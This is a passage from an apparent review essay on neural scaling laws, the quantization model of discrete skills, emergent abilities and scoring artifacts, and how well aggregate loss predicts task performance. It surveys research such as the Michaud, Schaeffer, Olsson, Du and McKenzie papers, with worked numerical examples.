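*p*ₖ = *k*^(−(1+α)) / ζ(1+α)

The constant ζ(1+α) is the sum of *k*^(−(1+α)) over all *k*, and dividing by it makes the fractions add up to one. Suppose that the loss on a skill's tokens is *b* before the network learns the skill and *a* afterwards, with the same two values for every skill. A network with no skills then has a loss of *b*, a network with all of them has a loss of *a*, and *b* − *a* is the removable loss. After *n* skills, the part that remains is proportional to the total frequency of the skills that the network still lacks:

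*L*ₙ − *a* = (*b* − *a*)(*p*ₙ₊₁ + *p*ₙ₊₂ + …) ≈ (*b* − *a*) × *n*^(−α) / (α ζ(1+α))

The last step replaces the sum with an integral, the area under the curve *x*^(−(1+α)) from *n* to infinity, which equals *n*^(−α)/α. The frequencies fall with an exponent of 1 + α, so the remaining loss falls with an exponent of α.

If α is 0.5, ζ(1.5) is about 2.61 and the most common skill helps with 38% of tokens. About 7.7% of the removable loss remains after 100 skills, and 0.77% after 10,000. The next skill then helps with 0.38 tokens in a million, so learning it lowers the loss by less than a millionth of the initial removable loss. Real exponents can be much lower, and Michaud and colleagues measured 0.083 for one series of language models. With that exponent, 44% of the removable loss would remain after 10,000 skills, but the next skill would still remove less than four millionths of the initial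 removable loss.

Whether many jumps add up to a power law depends on how quickly skill frequencies fall. If each skill were half as common as the one before it, every new skill would halve the remaining loss, and all the jumps would look equally large on a logarithmic scale. With power-law frequencies, the next skill removes only a fraction α/*n* of the remaining loss, so the steps become harder to see as the network learns more.

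Deriving a scaling law also requires relating the number of skills, *n*, to the size of the network, *N*, or the amount of data, *D*. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to *N* and the removable loss falls as *N*^(−α). If a network instead needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, the removable loss falls as *D*^(−α/(1+α)). Zou and colleagues later derived this exponent in the same way from pattern frequencies.

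The model therefore implies that the exponent for data is always lower than the exponent for model size. Michaud and colleagues compared this prediction with published exponents and found them too inconsistent to confirm or rule it out. The original Chinchilla constants mildly supported it, since an exponent of 0.339 for model size implies 0.253 for data, and the fitted value was 0.285. The corrected 2024 fit removed this support. Its exponent for model size, 0.348, implies 0.258 for data, but the fitted value is 0.366.

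### Toy data and real text

To check that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset from 500 puzzles. Each input had 500 control bits, with exactly one switched on, followed by 100 random bits. The active control bit determined which three random bits mattered, and the network had to predict whether the number of ones among those three was odd or even. Learning which three bits belong to one puzzle doesn't help with another. The puzzles' frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4, so the most common appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest.

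On each puzzle, a small network's loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped to nearly zero. The common puzzles dropped first, roughly in order of frequency. Because the drops came at different times, the average loss fell smoothly, following a power law in network width, training time and amount of data. The exponents did not always match the theory. For training time, the measured exponent was 0.45 rather than the predicted 0.29, partly because the networks learned rare puzzles faster than expected. The experiment is good evidence that separate drops can add up to a power law, but it cannot show that language works this way, because the team built both the separate skills and their power-law frequencies into the data.

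Michaud and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, recording the loss on each of about 10 million tokens. On some tokens, the loss dropped sharply between one model size and the next. More often, it fell at several sizes. They borrowed terms from genetics for the two cases. A monogenic token depends on one skill, as cystic fibrosis depends on one gene, and a polygenic token depends on many.

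This distinction makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Gradual improvement on a token could come from several discrete skills or from a process that isn't discrete at all. The sharp drops are ambiguous too, because each model size had only one training run and a drop on a single token might be noise. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete, and that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation.

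*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) reports that performance on some tasks jumps between finished models of different sizes but improves only gradually during the training of a single model, although the scores fluctuate a lot from step to step. A jump between two model sizes therefore doesn't establish that any model learned the task suddenly.

Michaud and colleagues also tried to measure how often language models use each skill. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly and with high confidence. For each token, they calculated the gradient, which describes how small changes to the model's parameters would affect the loss on that token. Tokens with similar gradients probably rely on the same parts of the network, so the team grouped the tokens by how similar their gradients were. Many of the groups matched a recognizable skill.

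If the groups correspond to skills, their sizes should follow the same power law as the frequencies. On a log-log plot of size against rank, the loss exponent of 0.083 implies a slope of −1.083. The team measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, and described the result as tentative.

This evidence is weaker than the closeness of the two slopes suggests. The loss exponent is the steepness of the slope minus one, so a slope of −1.24 implies an exponent of 0.24, nearly three times the measured value. The margin of error is wide enough to include the 0.35 of the refitted Chinchilla law as well. The same method gave a slope of about −1.1 on the 500 puzzles, where the team knew the true slope was −1.4. The test also covers only skills that the smallest model already had, so it provides no information about the frequencies of skills that appear in larger models, which a forecaster would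 want to know.

### A power law without jumps

We can't tell from the smooth loss law whether skills are discrete. Suppose the removable loss on each skill's tokens falls exponentially as the network sees more examples of that skill, with no jump. If the frequencies follow the same power law as before, the average loss still falls as *D*^(−α/(1+α)). The distribution of frequencies sets the exponent, and how the network learns each skill affects only the coefficient.

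A similar effect occurs after training, when a model gets several attempts at a problem. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined a puzzle in earlier results on repeated sampling, in which a model attempts each problem *k* times and solves it if any attempt is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially with *k*. For *p* = 0.1, it is 35% after ten attempts and 0.003% after a hundred. But in the earlier results, the average failure rate across a whole set of problems fell as a power law, which is much slower.

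The hardest problems account for the difference. Imagine a set in which *p* is spread evenly between zero and one. The average failure rate after *k* attempts is

∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)^*k* d*p* = 1/(*k* + 1)

After a hundred attempts, about 1% of problems are still unsolved, and more than 99% of those have a success probability below 5% per attempt. The model solves the easier problems quickly, so they stop affecting the average. The remaining failure rate depends on how many problems the model has only a very small but nonzero chance of solving.

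Schaeffer and colleagues proved more generally that the average failure rate falls as *k*^(−*b*) for large *k* if the density of problems near *p* = 0 is proportional to *p*^(*b*−1) and, under mild conditions, only if it is. The even spread has *b* = 1. A smaller *b* means that more problems are close to impossible, so the average falls more slowly. The team confirmed the exponential fall on single problems and the power law in the average for Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems. The theorem also explains why one model's average failure rate fell faster than any power law on a different set of tasks. That model succeeded at least once on every item within the permitted number of attempts, so its distribution lacked the necessary tail near *p* = 0.

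This can help researchers forecast the average. They normally estimate the exponent by fitting a line to the average, but Schaeffer and colleagues instead estimated the distribution of single-attempt success rates and calculated the exponent from it. On artificial data with a known exponent, their error was about a tenth as large as the error from fitting a line.

The reverse calculation is much harder. The exponent gives the shape of the distribution near zero, but it doesn't identify the hard problems or their individual success rates. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that training loss may behave similarly, as a sum of many terms that shrink at different rates, with the slowest dominating once compute is large.

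### A dangerous skill worth a millionth of a nat

Like learning to add, acquiring a dangerous skill may barely change the aggregate loss. Suppose a skill useful for cyberattacks matters for one token in a million and lowers the loss on those tokens by one nat, multiplying the probability of the correct token by about 2.7. The aggregate loss then falls by a millionth of a nat. The five-constant equation's typical error on the Chinchilla losses is 0.022 nats, which is 22,000 times as large. According to the refitted constants, training a model like Chinchilla with about 0.004% more compute would also lower its loss by a millionth of a nat. So would predicting commas better by 0.000025 nats, if commas make up 4% of tokens.

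A more accurate scaling law wouldn't solve this problem, because measurements of the loss are too noisy. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 3 nats, a test on 10 million tokens gives the average to within about 0.001 nats, which is a thousand times larger than the effect of a millionth of a nat. Comparing two models on the same tokens would cancel some of this noise, but a fall that small could still come from the cyberattack skill, from better prediction of commas or from anything else.

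Averaging over millions of tokens makes the loss law reliable, but it also removes the information about any single skill. Chance gains and losses on individual tokens largely cancel, so the average depends mostly on scale. Each skill affects the average in proportion to the fraction of tokens that use it. Someone who knows the model size and data may not need other details of the network to predict its average loss, but would need them to predict whether it has a particular skill. Two models with exactly the same loss can differ in whether they have that skill.

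Michaud and colleagues propose that one could use the quantization model to forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. If a cyberattack skill matters for one token in a million and a network needs 10,000 examples to learn it, the network should acquire it after about 10 billion tokens. But nobody knows the required number of examples in advance. The forecast also assumes that the skill is a single unit, independent of all others, whereas a cyberattack requires many skills that build on each other. Michaud and colleagues concede that such a hierarchy may be more realistic than independent skills.

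Skills that a model uses often have a larger effect on the loss. One that saves a nat on one token in a hundred lowers the aggregate loss by 0.01 nats. This is only about half the typical fitting error, so it would be hard to detect by comparing models of different sizes, but it could appear as a sudden drop within one training run. A component shared by 10,000 rare skills could lower the loss by the same amount if all of them became available at once. An observer could then tell that the network had changed, but not which abilities it had gained.

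### When a change inside the network shows in the loss

The best-known visible change is the formation of induction heads. An attention head is a part of a transformer that brings in information from earlier tokens. An induction head is one that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If "Mrs Dursley" has appeared several times in a text, for example, induction heads make the model more likely to predict "Dursley" after the next "Mrs".

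*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. In those with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Over the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text. Before this change, the loss at the 500th token of a passage was less than 0.15 nats below the loss at the 50th. Afterwards the gap was about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training. The aggregate loss curve had a small bump at this point, where the loss briefly fell faster.

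The bump was visible because repetition is so common in text. Olsson and colleagues point out that the emergence of arithmetic, by contrast, "would be microscopic on the loss curve". The change behind the bump did not improve every prediction. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because they now expected "Dursley" after "Mrs".

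The evidence that induction heads cause the improvement is strong only for small models. When the team removed these heads from small transformers, the models lost most of the benefit they got from earlier text. One-layer transformers normally can't form induction heads and show no bump, but when the team changed the design so that one layer could form them, the improvement appeared there too. For large models, the team showed only that the heads formed at the same time as the improvement, in some cases from as few as 15 snapshots of the training run. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports the same coincidence in a controlled artificial task, where the loss fell suddenly to almost zero as the induction circuits formed.

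A scaling law fitted to finished models would not show this change, because every model with at least two layers goes through it early in training. The exception is among the smallest models, where induction heads may help explain the lump that Kaplan and colleagues saw between one-layer and two-layer models.

Learning grammar can also produce a visible drop in the loss. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained versions of BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. The loss fell steeply between 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. At the start of the drop, some attention heads abruptly began to link grammatically connected words, such as a verb and its object. Shortly afterwards, the models improved sharply on a test of identifying which of two similar sentences is grammatical.

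The order of events suggested that the internal structure made the ability possible. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding a training penalty that discouraged attention between grammatically linked words. The structure then failed to form, and the models never developed the more complex grammatical abilities. However, the penalized models still had a sudden drop in loss, which came earlier, at about 6,000 steps, and which the team attributes to a competing strategy. A sudden drop in loss is therefore decent evidence that a network has changed internally, but it doesn't reliably show what the network has learned.

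Averaging the loss hides other changes. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) trained a transformer with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers, then grouped the output tokens by their individual loss curves to find those that improved at the same time. This separated the tokens by digit position, since the model learned hundreds and units at different times. It did not isolate the tokens that required carrying a 1 from the previous column. Even in the best group, only 51% of the tokens involved a carry.

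One token can depend on several skills, so separating the tokens was not enough. The digit in the hundreds column, for example, may require both ordinary addition and a carry, and its loss curve then combines progress on both. Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore split each token's curve again, this time by direction in parameter space. Over a short stretch of training, the change in loss is roughly the slope of the loss in each direction times the distance moved in that direction, summed over all directions. The team chose about 50 directions in which the loss surface curved most strongly and grouped the tokens separately for each. In the best group, 97% of the tokens now involved a carry. Some of this gain may come from having many more groups to choose from, but a group in one of the two leading directions already reached 90%.

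They also looked for groups that improved suddenly after the ordinary loss curve had levelled off. They found none using the ordinary curves, but when they split the loss by direction, they found such improvements in 36% of groups. A 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia gave similar results for grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The method requires frequent snapshots and curvature calculations that take a lot of compute, and the team has used it only on small models.

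A network can also make progress that doesn't yet lower the loss on any token. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on ten tasks with known algorithms, including binary addition and finding the shortest path through a network of points. On six tasks, the loss barely improved over a wide range of compute and then fell quickly. Each model learned only one task, so averaging over unrelated skills could not explain the flat stretch.

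Naidu and colleagues used linear probes, simple classifiers that test whether a particular quantity can be read from a network's internal activity. For addition, probes could read some of the carry bits before the loss began to fall. The researchers call such quantities quiet features. In a model that could add 16-bit numbers almost perfectly, erasing the carry feature raised the loss from nearly zero to 0.03, while erasing a random direction had practically no effect. Erasing another quiet feature, the next bit of the first number, made no difference for 16-bit numbers but did for longer ones. At the largest compute budgets, many quiet features again became harder to read, perhaps because the networks had found other representations.

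Naidu and colleagues suggest that the loss stays flat because a network that has learned only some of the necessary steps still gets the answer wrong. The parts of a skill can form well before the skill is usable, which fits poorly with the quantization model's picture of indivisible skills. Measuring the loss on a single dangerous task would avoid dilution by other text, but it could still give no warning. Probing for the parts might give one, but Naidu and colleagues knew which parts to look for because they had chosen tasks with textbook algorithms. Most of the abilities people worry about have no such algorithm.

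## How well loss predicts performance on a given task

Models trained on the same body of text mostly have similar abilities when they have the same loss, even if one is small and trained on a lot of the text and the other is large and trained on less. This may not hold for models trained on different text. If loss determined a model's abilities however the model was trained, it would be like a state variable in thermodynamics, such as temperature or pressure, which describes the present condition of a gas regardless of its history. A developer could then forecast a test score in two steps, by predicting loss from compute and the score from loss.

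### Equal loss, equal scores

*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* covers OPT, a public family of models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters that share a tokenizer and a training set. Perplexity predicted scores well, regardless of model size, on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests. Models of different sizes also made similar single-token predictions at the same perplexity. The proposed explanation is that models of every size learn the same things in the same order, and models with equal perplexity have reached the same point in that order.

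The researchers also searched for text that small models predict better than large ones. The large models were better even at predicting random words and wrong answers to test questions. The researchers found such text only by generating it, which they did by subtracting a 30-billion-parameter model's probabilities from those of a 125-million-parameter model. The results were grammatical but odd, such as "Fortunately, it wasn't all that great". Most of the larger models got worse at predicting this text during training while the smallest kept improving, so overall perplexity was a poorer guide to how well a model predicted it.

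Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. Three of the models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, and the team tested them about every 43 billion tokens during training, up to 3 trillion. Another 28 had between 300 million and 6 billion parameters and trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens. In both groups, models of different sizes fell on nearly the same curve when the team plotted score against loss.

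For the three larger models, the correlation between loss and score ranged from −0.83 to −0.99, depending on the test. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, since any two quantities that improve steadily during training are strongly correlated. It is more convincing that models of different sizes fall on the same curve. Du and colleagues also read losses and scores off the published charts for LLaMA, a family of models from Meta. Most of the points again lay on one curve, but the 65-billion-parameter model did worse than smaller ones at equal loss during the first tenth of its training. They suspect that smoothing in the published charts caused this.

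A single curve can still have a sharp bend. On eight of the tests, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, then began to improve. These four were MMLU and C-Eval, collections of exam questions in English and Chinese respectively, GSM8K, a set of math word problems in English, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Du and colleagues therefore propose calling an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it.

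The threshold of 2.2 nats depends on the tokenizer and the text, so other developers could not reuse it. It would also have been hard to find in advance, because all 28 smaller models scored close to chance on these four tests, with no upward trend.

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang and colleagues, 2024) extends the comparison to about 30 public models from different developers. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because likely tokens need fewer bits. Measuring compression in bits per character makes models with different tokenizers comparable. Average benchmark scores rose almost linearly as compression improved. Huang and colleagues averaged over several benchmarks and matched the text to the ability, using computer code for programming tests, for example. Their result therefore supports using loss on relevant text to predict average scores, but it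 doesn't show that training data is irrelevant or that aggregate loss determines each ability.

### When the training data differ

In 2025, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models with equal loss have equal capability even when they differ in size, hyperparameters, architecture or tokenizer, provided that they are trained on the same data. Lourie and colleagues (2026) base their method for small experiments on this finding and warn that changing the data breaks the relation. They treat the finding as an assumption to check, so they compared two transformer designs that differ in where they put the normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. On several easy tests, both designs followed the same curve of accuracy against loss.

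Developers often improve a model by changing its training text, for example by adding code or removing low-quality web pages. The curve that related loss to task scores in the previous generation of models may then no longer apply, even if the new model's loss matches the prediction.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes an example from Elhady and colleagues (2025). They continued training Llama 2, an English-centred model with 7 billion parameters, on Basque, Arabic or Indonesian text. For each language, they trained one version on the new language alone and another on a mixture with 20% English. The two versions ended with almost the same perplexity in the new language, but their accuracy on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven percentage points. In Basque, the mixed version's accuracy jumped by eight points between 2,000 and 4,000 training steps,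 while the other version's never rose sharply.

To find the cause, Elhady and colleagues wrote seven simple tasks that a model can learn only from examples in the prompt, such as picking the largest number in a list. The version without English lost nearly all of this ability within 2,000 steps, while the mixed version kept over 94% of it. The two versions had equal loss on Basque text, so the damage did not show there. But their aggregate loss, measured on text that included English, would probably have differed.

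Elhady and colleagues also found two ways to restore the missing improvement. One was to include English only in the first 10% of the additional training. The other was to keep a running average of the parameters, which prevented them from changing too quickly and required no English. The second method suggests that how the parameters change during training can matter as well as the data, at least when training starts from an existing model.

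*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu and colleagues, 2022) had already reported a case in which models with the same loss performed differently after fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. The differences appeared when the researchers continued training after the loss had stopped falling, used a larger network, or changed the training algorithm. They worked with simplified data on which a model could reach the lowest possible loss. No model is known to have done so on ordinary text, so the result is stronger evidence that models with equal loss can differ than that they often do.

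The mix of training data can also determine whether a model learns a set of facts at all. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed a small share of invented biographies into ordinary web text. When that share was below a critical value, the model memorized almost nothing from the biographies, even after seeing each fact thousands of times.

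They explain this with a model that has limited capacity and uses it where it reduces the loss most. If the loss on web text is *AM*^(−α) + *C* for a model with *M* parameters, adding a little capacity for web text lowers the loss at a rate proportional to *M*^(−(α+1)). Storing a fact takes a fixed amount of capacity and lowers the loss in proportion to how often the fact appears. The fact is therefore worth storing only if its frequency is above a threshold proportional to *M*^(−(α+1)). With the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.348, a model ten times as large would have a threshold about 22 times lower. Facts just below the threshold for the smaller model would be well above it for the larger one, so knowledge of a group of them could appear at once.

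### Do the jumps come from the scoring?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the way researchers score answers produces jumps like the one in GPT-3's three-digit addition. Exact-match scoring gives no credit unless every token is right. If an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its score is *p*¹⁰. Increasing *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the score from 0.1% to 35%.

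The same reasoning makes the addition results look less dramatic. If an answer consists of three digits and errors are independent, GPT-3's scores of 1%, 8% and 80% at 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters correspond to 22%, 43% and 93% of digits correct. Accuracy per digit would then rise by about 19 percentage points per doubling in size between 6 and 13 billion parameters, and by about 13 points per doubling between 13 and 175 billion. Over the same ranges, the gain in fully correct answers increases from 6 points per doubling to 19. The per-digit figures are only estimates, because a carry links neighbouring digits, some answers have four digits, and GPT-3 may have treated several digits as one token.

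Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo rescored GPT-3's answers to harder sums and multiplications by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to change to correct an answer. The improvement then looked smooth. They also pointed out that low accuracy can look like zero on a small test. A model that gets one sum in a thousand right will usually get none right on a test of 100 sums, and its accuracy is hard to distinguish from zero on that test until it is well above 1%. The BIG-Bench team had already noticed that giving partial credit made some jumps disappear.

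*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* disputes several steps in this argument. Edit distance is a strange measure of arithmetic because it treats 2724 as one small edit away from the correct answer, 9724, even though it is wrong by 7,000. Some of the curves presented as smooth are irregular, and others use a logarithmic axis, on which a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% looks modest. The survey also questions a count that found few jumps in BIG-Bench, which required the total improvement to be more than 100 times the median difference between successive models. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have a ratio of only 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump.

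The two sides are partly answering different questions. Partial credit can reveal progress that exact scoring misses, which helps people looking for early signs of an ability. But a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, and a program with one wrong character may not run. People who need to know when a model becomes useful or harmful therefore care about the exact score, even if its sudden rise only reflects the need for many small steps to all succeed.

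Researchers who already have the results can try several scores and report the one that gives a smooth curve, but a forecaster has to choose the score and the shape of its curve before the large model exists. The forecaster then has to convert the prediction back into the ability that matters, which magnifies errors. If the forecast for per-token accuracy on a ten-token answer is between 0.87 and 0.93, the exact-match score could be anywhere from 25% to 48%. For a complicated task, the forecaster may not know how many steps have to go right.

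### Jumps under smooth scores

Some jumps in performance remain when the scoring method changes. Wei and colleagues found sharp rises under partial credit for tasks such as modular arithmetic and writing words in a phonetic alphabet. Du and colleagues tested models on MMLU and C-Eval, where a model only has to choose one of a few options, so a flat stretch can't be explained by the need to get many tokens right in a row. They measured the probability that the models gave to the correct option, which changes continuously. This probability stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats and then rose, as accuracy did.

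A third measure, the Brier score, began to improve before the threshold. It adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.25 and one wrong option 0.75 has a Brier score of 0.75² + 0.75², or 1.125. If it spreads its probability equally over four options, its score improves to 0.75, although the correct option still has a probability of 0.25. The early improvement may therefore show only that the models had become less confident in wrong answers. The results for the other two measures are good evidence of a real threshold, after which performance improves gradually.

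Random variation between training runs offers another explanation. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* summarises work by Zhao and colleagues (2026), who trained 200 to 250 small transformers at each of several sizes on two tasks, counting and adding long numbers. The runs at each size differed only in their random seeds. Near the size where the ability appeared, most runs either clearly succeeded or clearly failed. The probability of success rose smoothly with size.

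Suppose 30% of training runs at a given model size reach 90% accuracy and the rest reach 10%. The average is 34%, although no run scores near that. A developer who trains one model of each size sees only one score from each size's distribution, so the same trend can look like a sudden jump or a steady rise. Zhao and colleagues still found a split between successful and failed runs when they switched to a continuous score based on loss.

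They also tested two language models, of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, using 80 seeds. Training so many models from scratch would have cost too much, so they reset only the last attention layer and the output layer and then continued training. MMLU scores again fell into separate groups. This is weaker evidence about large training runs, since most of each network started from the same parameters. If full runs behave the same way, even a perfect forecast of the average score could be badly wrong about the one model a company trains.

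Sun and Wang (2025) instead looked at thousands of finished models on a public leaderboard. According to the same survey, none of the 12 benchmarks they examined showed a sharp rise with model size. But if each model family acquired an ability suddenly, at a different size, the average across families would still rise gradually. The results are therefore evidence against a single size at which an ability appears in all models, but not against sudden improvement within one family.

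The dispute matters a great deal for forecasting but little for emergence as effective law, because Krakauer and colleagues don't accept a curve of test scores as evidence of that kind of emergence, whether the scores change suddenly or smoothly.

### From compute to loss to score

The first step of a two-step forecast uses a scaling law to predict a model's loss. The second usually fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic function, to the scores of models already trained. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, describe this method as the standard one. With the signs arranged so that all the constants are positive, the score *y* at loss *L* is

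*y* = *b* + *a* / (1 + e^(*k*(*L* − *L*₀)))

Here *b* is the score from guessing, *a* + *b* is the highest score the curve can reach, *L*₀ is the loss at the midpoint, and *k* sets how steeply the score rises.

Suppose that *b* is 25%, *a* is 65%, *k* is 20 and *L*₀ is 2.0 nats. A model with a loss of 2.2 nats scores 26%, one with a loss of 2.0 scores 57.5%, and one with a loss of 1.9 scores 82%. If every model in the scaling ladder has a loss above 2.2, they all score between 25% and 26%. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone moves a score of 25% by more than a percentage point, so the results contain almost no information about *k* or *L*₀. The method works best when some of the smaller models already have part of the ability.

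Small errors in the predicted loss also become large errors in the predicted score. Near the middle of this curve, an error of 0.05 nats in either direction changes the predicted score from 57.5% to 42.5% or 72.5%. The original and corrected Chinchilla equations give losses for the same model that differ by about this amount. A loss forecast can therefore be accurate to within 3% and still be of little use for predicting a score.

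OpenAI's 2023 *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes a well-known successful prediction. Besides GPT-4's final loss, OpenAI predicted the model's performance on part of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It recorded the prediction before training finished. The measure was the average logarithm of the pass rate, the share of attempted programs that pass a problem's tests, and OpenAI assumed that the negative of this average falls as a power of compute. OpenAI predicted performance directly from compute rather than from loss, but it used a smooth score, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo advise.

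The forecast covered problems that even the small models solved occasionally. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Most of the predictions were close, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. A pass rate of zero has no finite logarithm, so this method can predict improvement only on problems that models have begun to solve, and it cannot predict when a new ability will appear.

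*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) explains that accuracy on multiple-choice tests is even harder to predict from loss because it depends on the probability of the right answer compared with a few specific wrong ones. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.02 and each wrong answer 0.01, with the rest going to tokens that aren't among the options. A larger model gives the right answer 0.30 and one wrong answer 0.40. The larger model's loss on the right answer is 2.7 nats lower, but it picks the wrong answer where the small model picked the right one.

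On 74 BIG-Bench tasks, larger OPT models gave higher probabilities to the wrong answers as well as the right ones. Scores improved because the gap between the two gradually widened. To forecast accuracy, one therefore has to predict how the probabilities of particular wrong answers will change, and the loss on the right answer doesn't determine that.

Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, reports an extreme case of loss improving without a gain in accuracy. Across OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, the loss on answers to MMLU mathematics questions fell from 3.1 to 2.1 nats, while accuracy stayed at 19% to 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Marín concludes that the models became confident in wrong answers. A simpler explanation is that they may only have learned to reply with one of the four answer letters, since guessing equally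 among the letters would give a loss of 1.39 nats, which is still lower than 2.1. The test used only 250 questions and models that were already old, so it is poor evidence of a ceiling on what language models can learn.

Forecasts of performance on single tasks have a mixed record. In a 2025 study, Lourie and colleagues found that as few as 39% of downstream tasks scaled reliably. The share depends on which tasks researchers include and how close a fit they require, but it is too low to assume that a particular task will follow a simple curve. Averages over many tasks are smoother, for the same reason that aggregate loss is.

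### Trends that reverse

A forecast can get even the direction of change wrong. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest for tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. The organizers received 99 entries and tested them on models trained with about 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. Eleven tasks won prizes. To rule out mislabelled questions, the organizers gave a sample from each task to people, whose answers matched the official ones at least 98% of the time.

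McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes:

| Suspected cause | Example | How larger models go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized text overrides the prompt | Repeat a sentence exactly, including a misspelling | They correct the misspelling |
| The training text contains bad patterns | Answer a question about a common misconception | They repeat the misconception |
| An easier task resembles the real one | Round 93,786.33378597 to two significant digits | They round to two decimal places |
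| Correct examples suggest the wrong rule | Judge whether a bet was wise | They judge by the outcome |

The last example is a task called Hindsight Neglect. In one question, David has a 94% chance of losing 50 dollars and a 6% chance of earning 5, so he can expect to lose 46.70 dollars on average. He plays and wins. The right answer is that he made a bad decision. But the prompt first gives ten worked examples in which good decisions always win money and bad ones always lose it. Small models perform at chance. Larger ones follow the pattern in the examples and judge the decision by its outcome, which makes them consistently wrong, and accuracy falls below chance at around 10²² training operations.

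Anyone extrapolating from those models would have expected GPT-4 to do very badly. In its technical report, OpenAI instead showed that GPT-4 did well on the task, and cited this as an example of an ability that remains hard to predict. Google's PaLM models also got worse at first as they grew, then much better. McKenzie and colleagues note that the GPT-4 version may have received further training on human feedback, so size alone may not explain the reversal.

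Task performance can also start to decline as models get larger. One of the prize-winning tasks tests whether a model obeys an instruction to ignore any instructions that come later in the prompt. Performance improved up to a certain model size and then declined. On questions with an added "not", such as "A beagle is not a type of…", small models performed at about chance, and many larger ones did worse than chance because they answered as if the "not" were absent. A better predictor of text can be worse at a task when the most familiar pattern gives the wrong answer. Aggregate loss doesn't show this because the familiar pattern is usually the right prediction.

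Opposite trends can also hide each other within one test. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes how Wu and Lo (2024) sorted questions by difficulty. Performance on hard questions fell with scale and then rose, while performance on easy ones rose, dipped and rose again. The two patterns partly cancelled out, so the total score stayed flat until both were rising, then seemed to jump. Fitting separate curves to easy and hard questions predicted the jump better than fitting one S-shaped curve to the total. However, the method uses results from existing models to sort the questions and locate the threshold, so its success so far is partly retrospective.

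### Learning from past training runs

If no single equation fits all tasks, a forecaster could instead learn from many earlier accuracy curves. Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network this way, using accuracy over time on 66 tasks from 144 training runs of language models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. The network takes a new model's accuracy during the first 20% of training and the probabilities that model gives to 256,000 single tokens, and predicts the model's accuracy for the rest of the run.

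The predictor's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the logistic method, even though Hu and colleagues gave the logistic method the true future loss. The advantage was largest on unfamiliar models, where the logistic method's error was about four times as high as on new runs of familiar ones. The predictor also forecast accuracy on 13 tasks left out of its training better than logistic curves fitted to those tasks. Each forecast came with a range meant to contain the true accuracy 80% of the time, and it did so 77.6% of the time.

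About 90% of the improvement over the logistic method came from learning how accuracy had developed in other runs, and only 10% came from the token probabilities. A version that received the average probability instead did worse on eight of ten groups of standard tests than a version with no information about text prediction. For these models, past accuracy on a task predicted future accuracy much better than average predictive performance did. The extra value of single-token probabilities also supports the view that averaging discards useful information.

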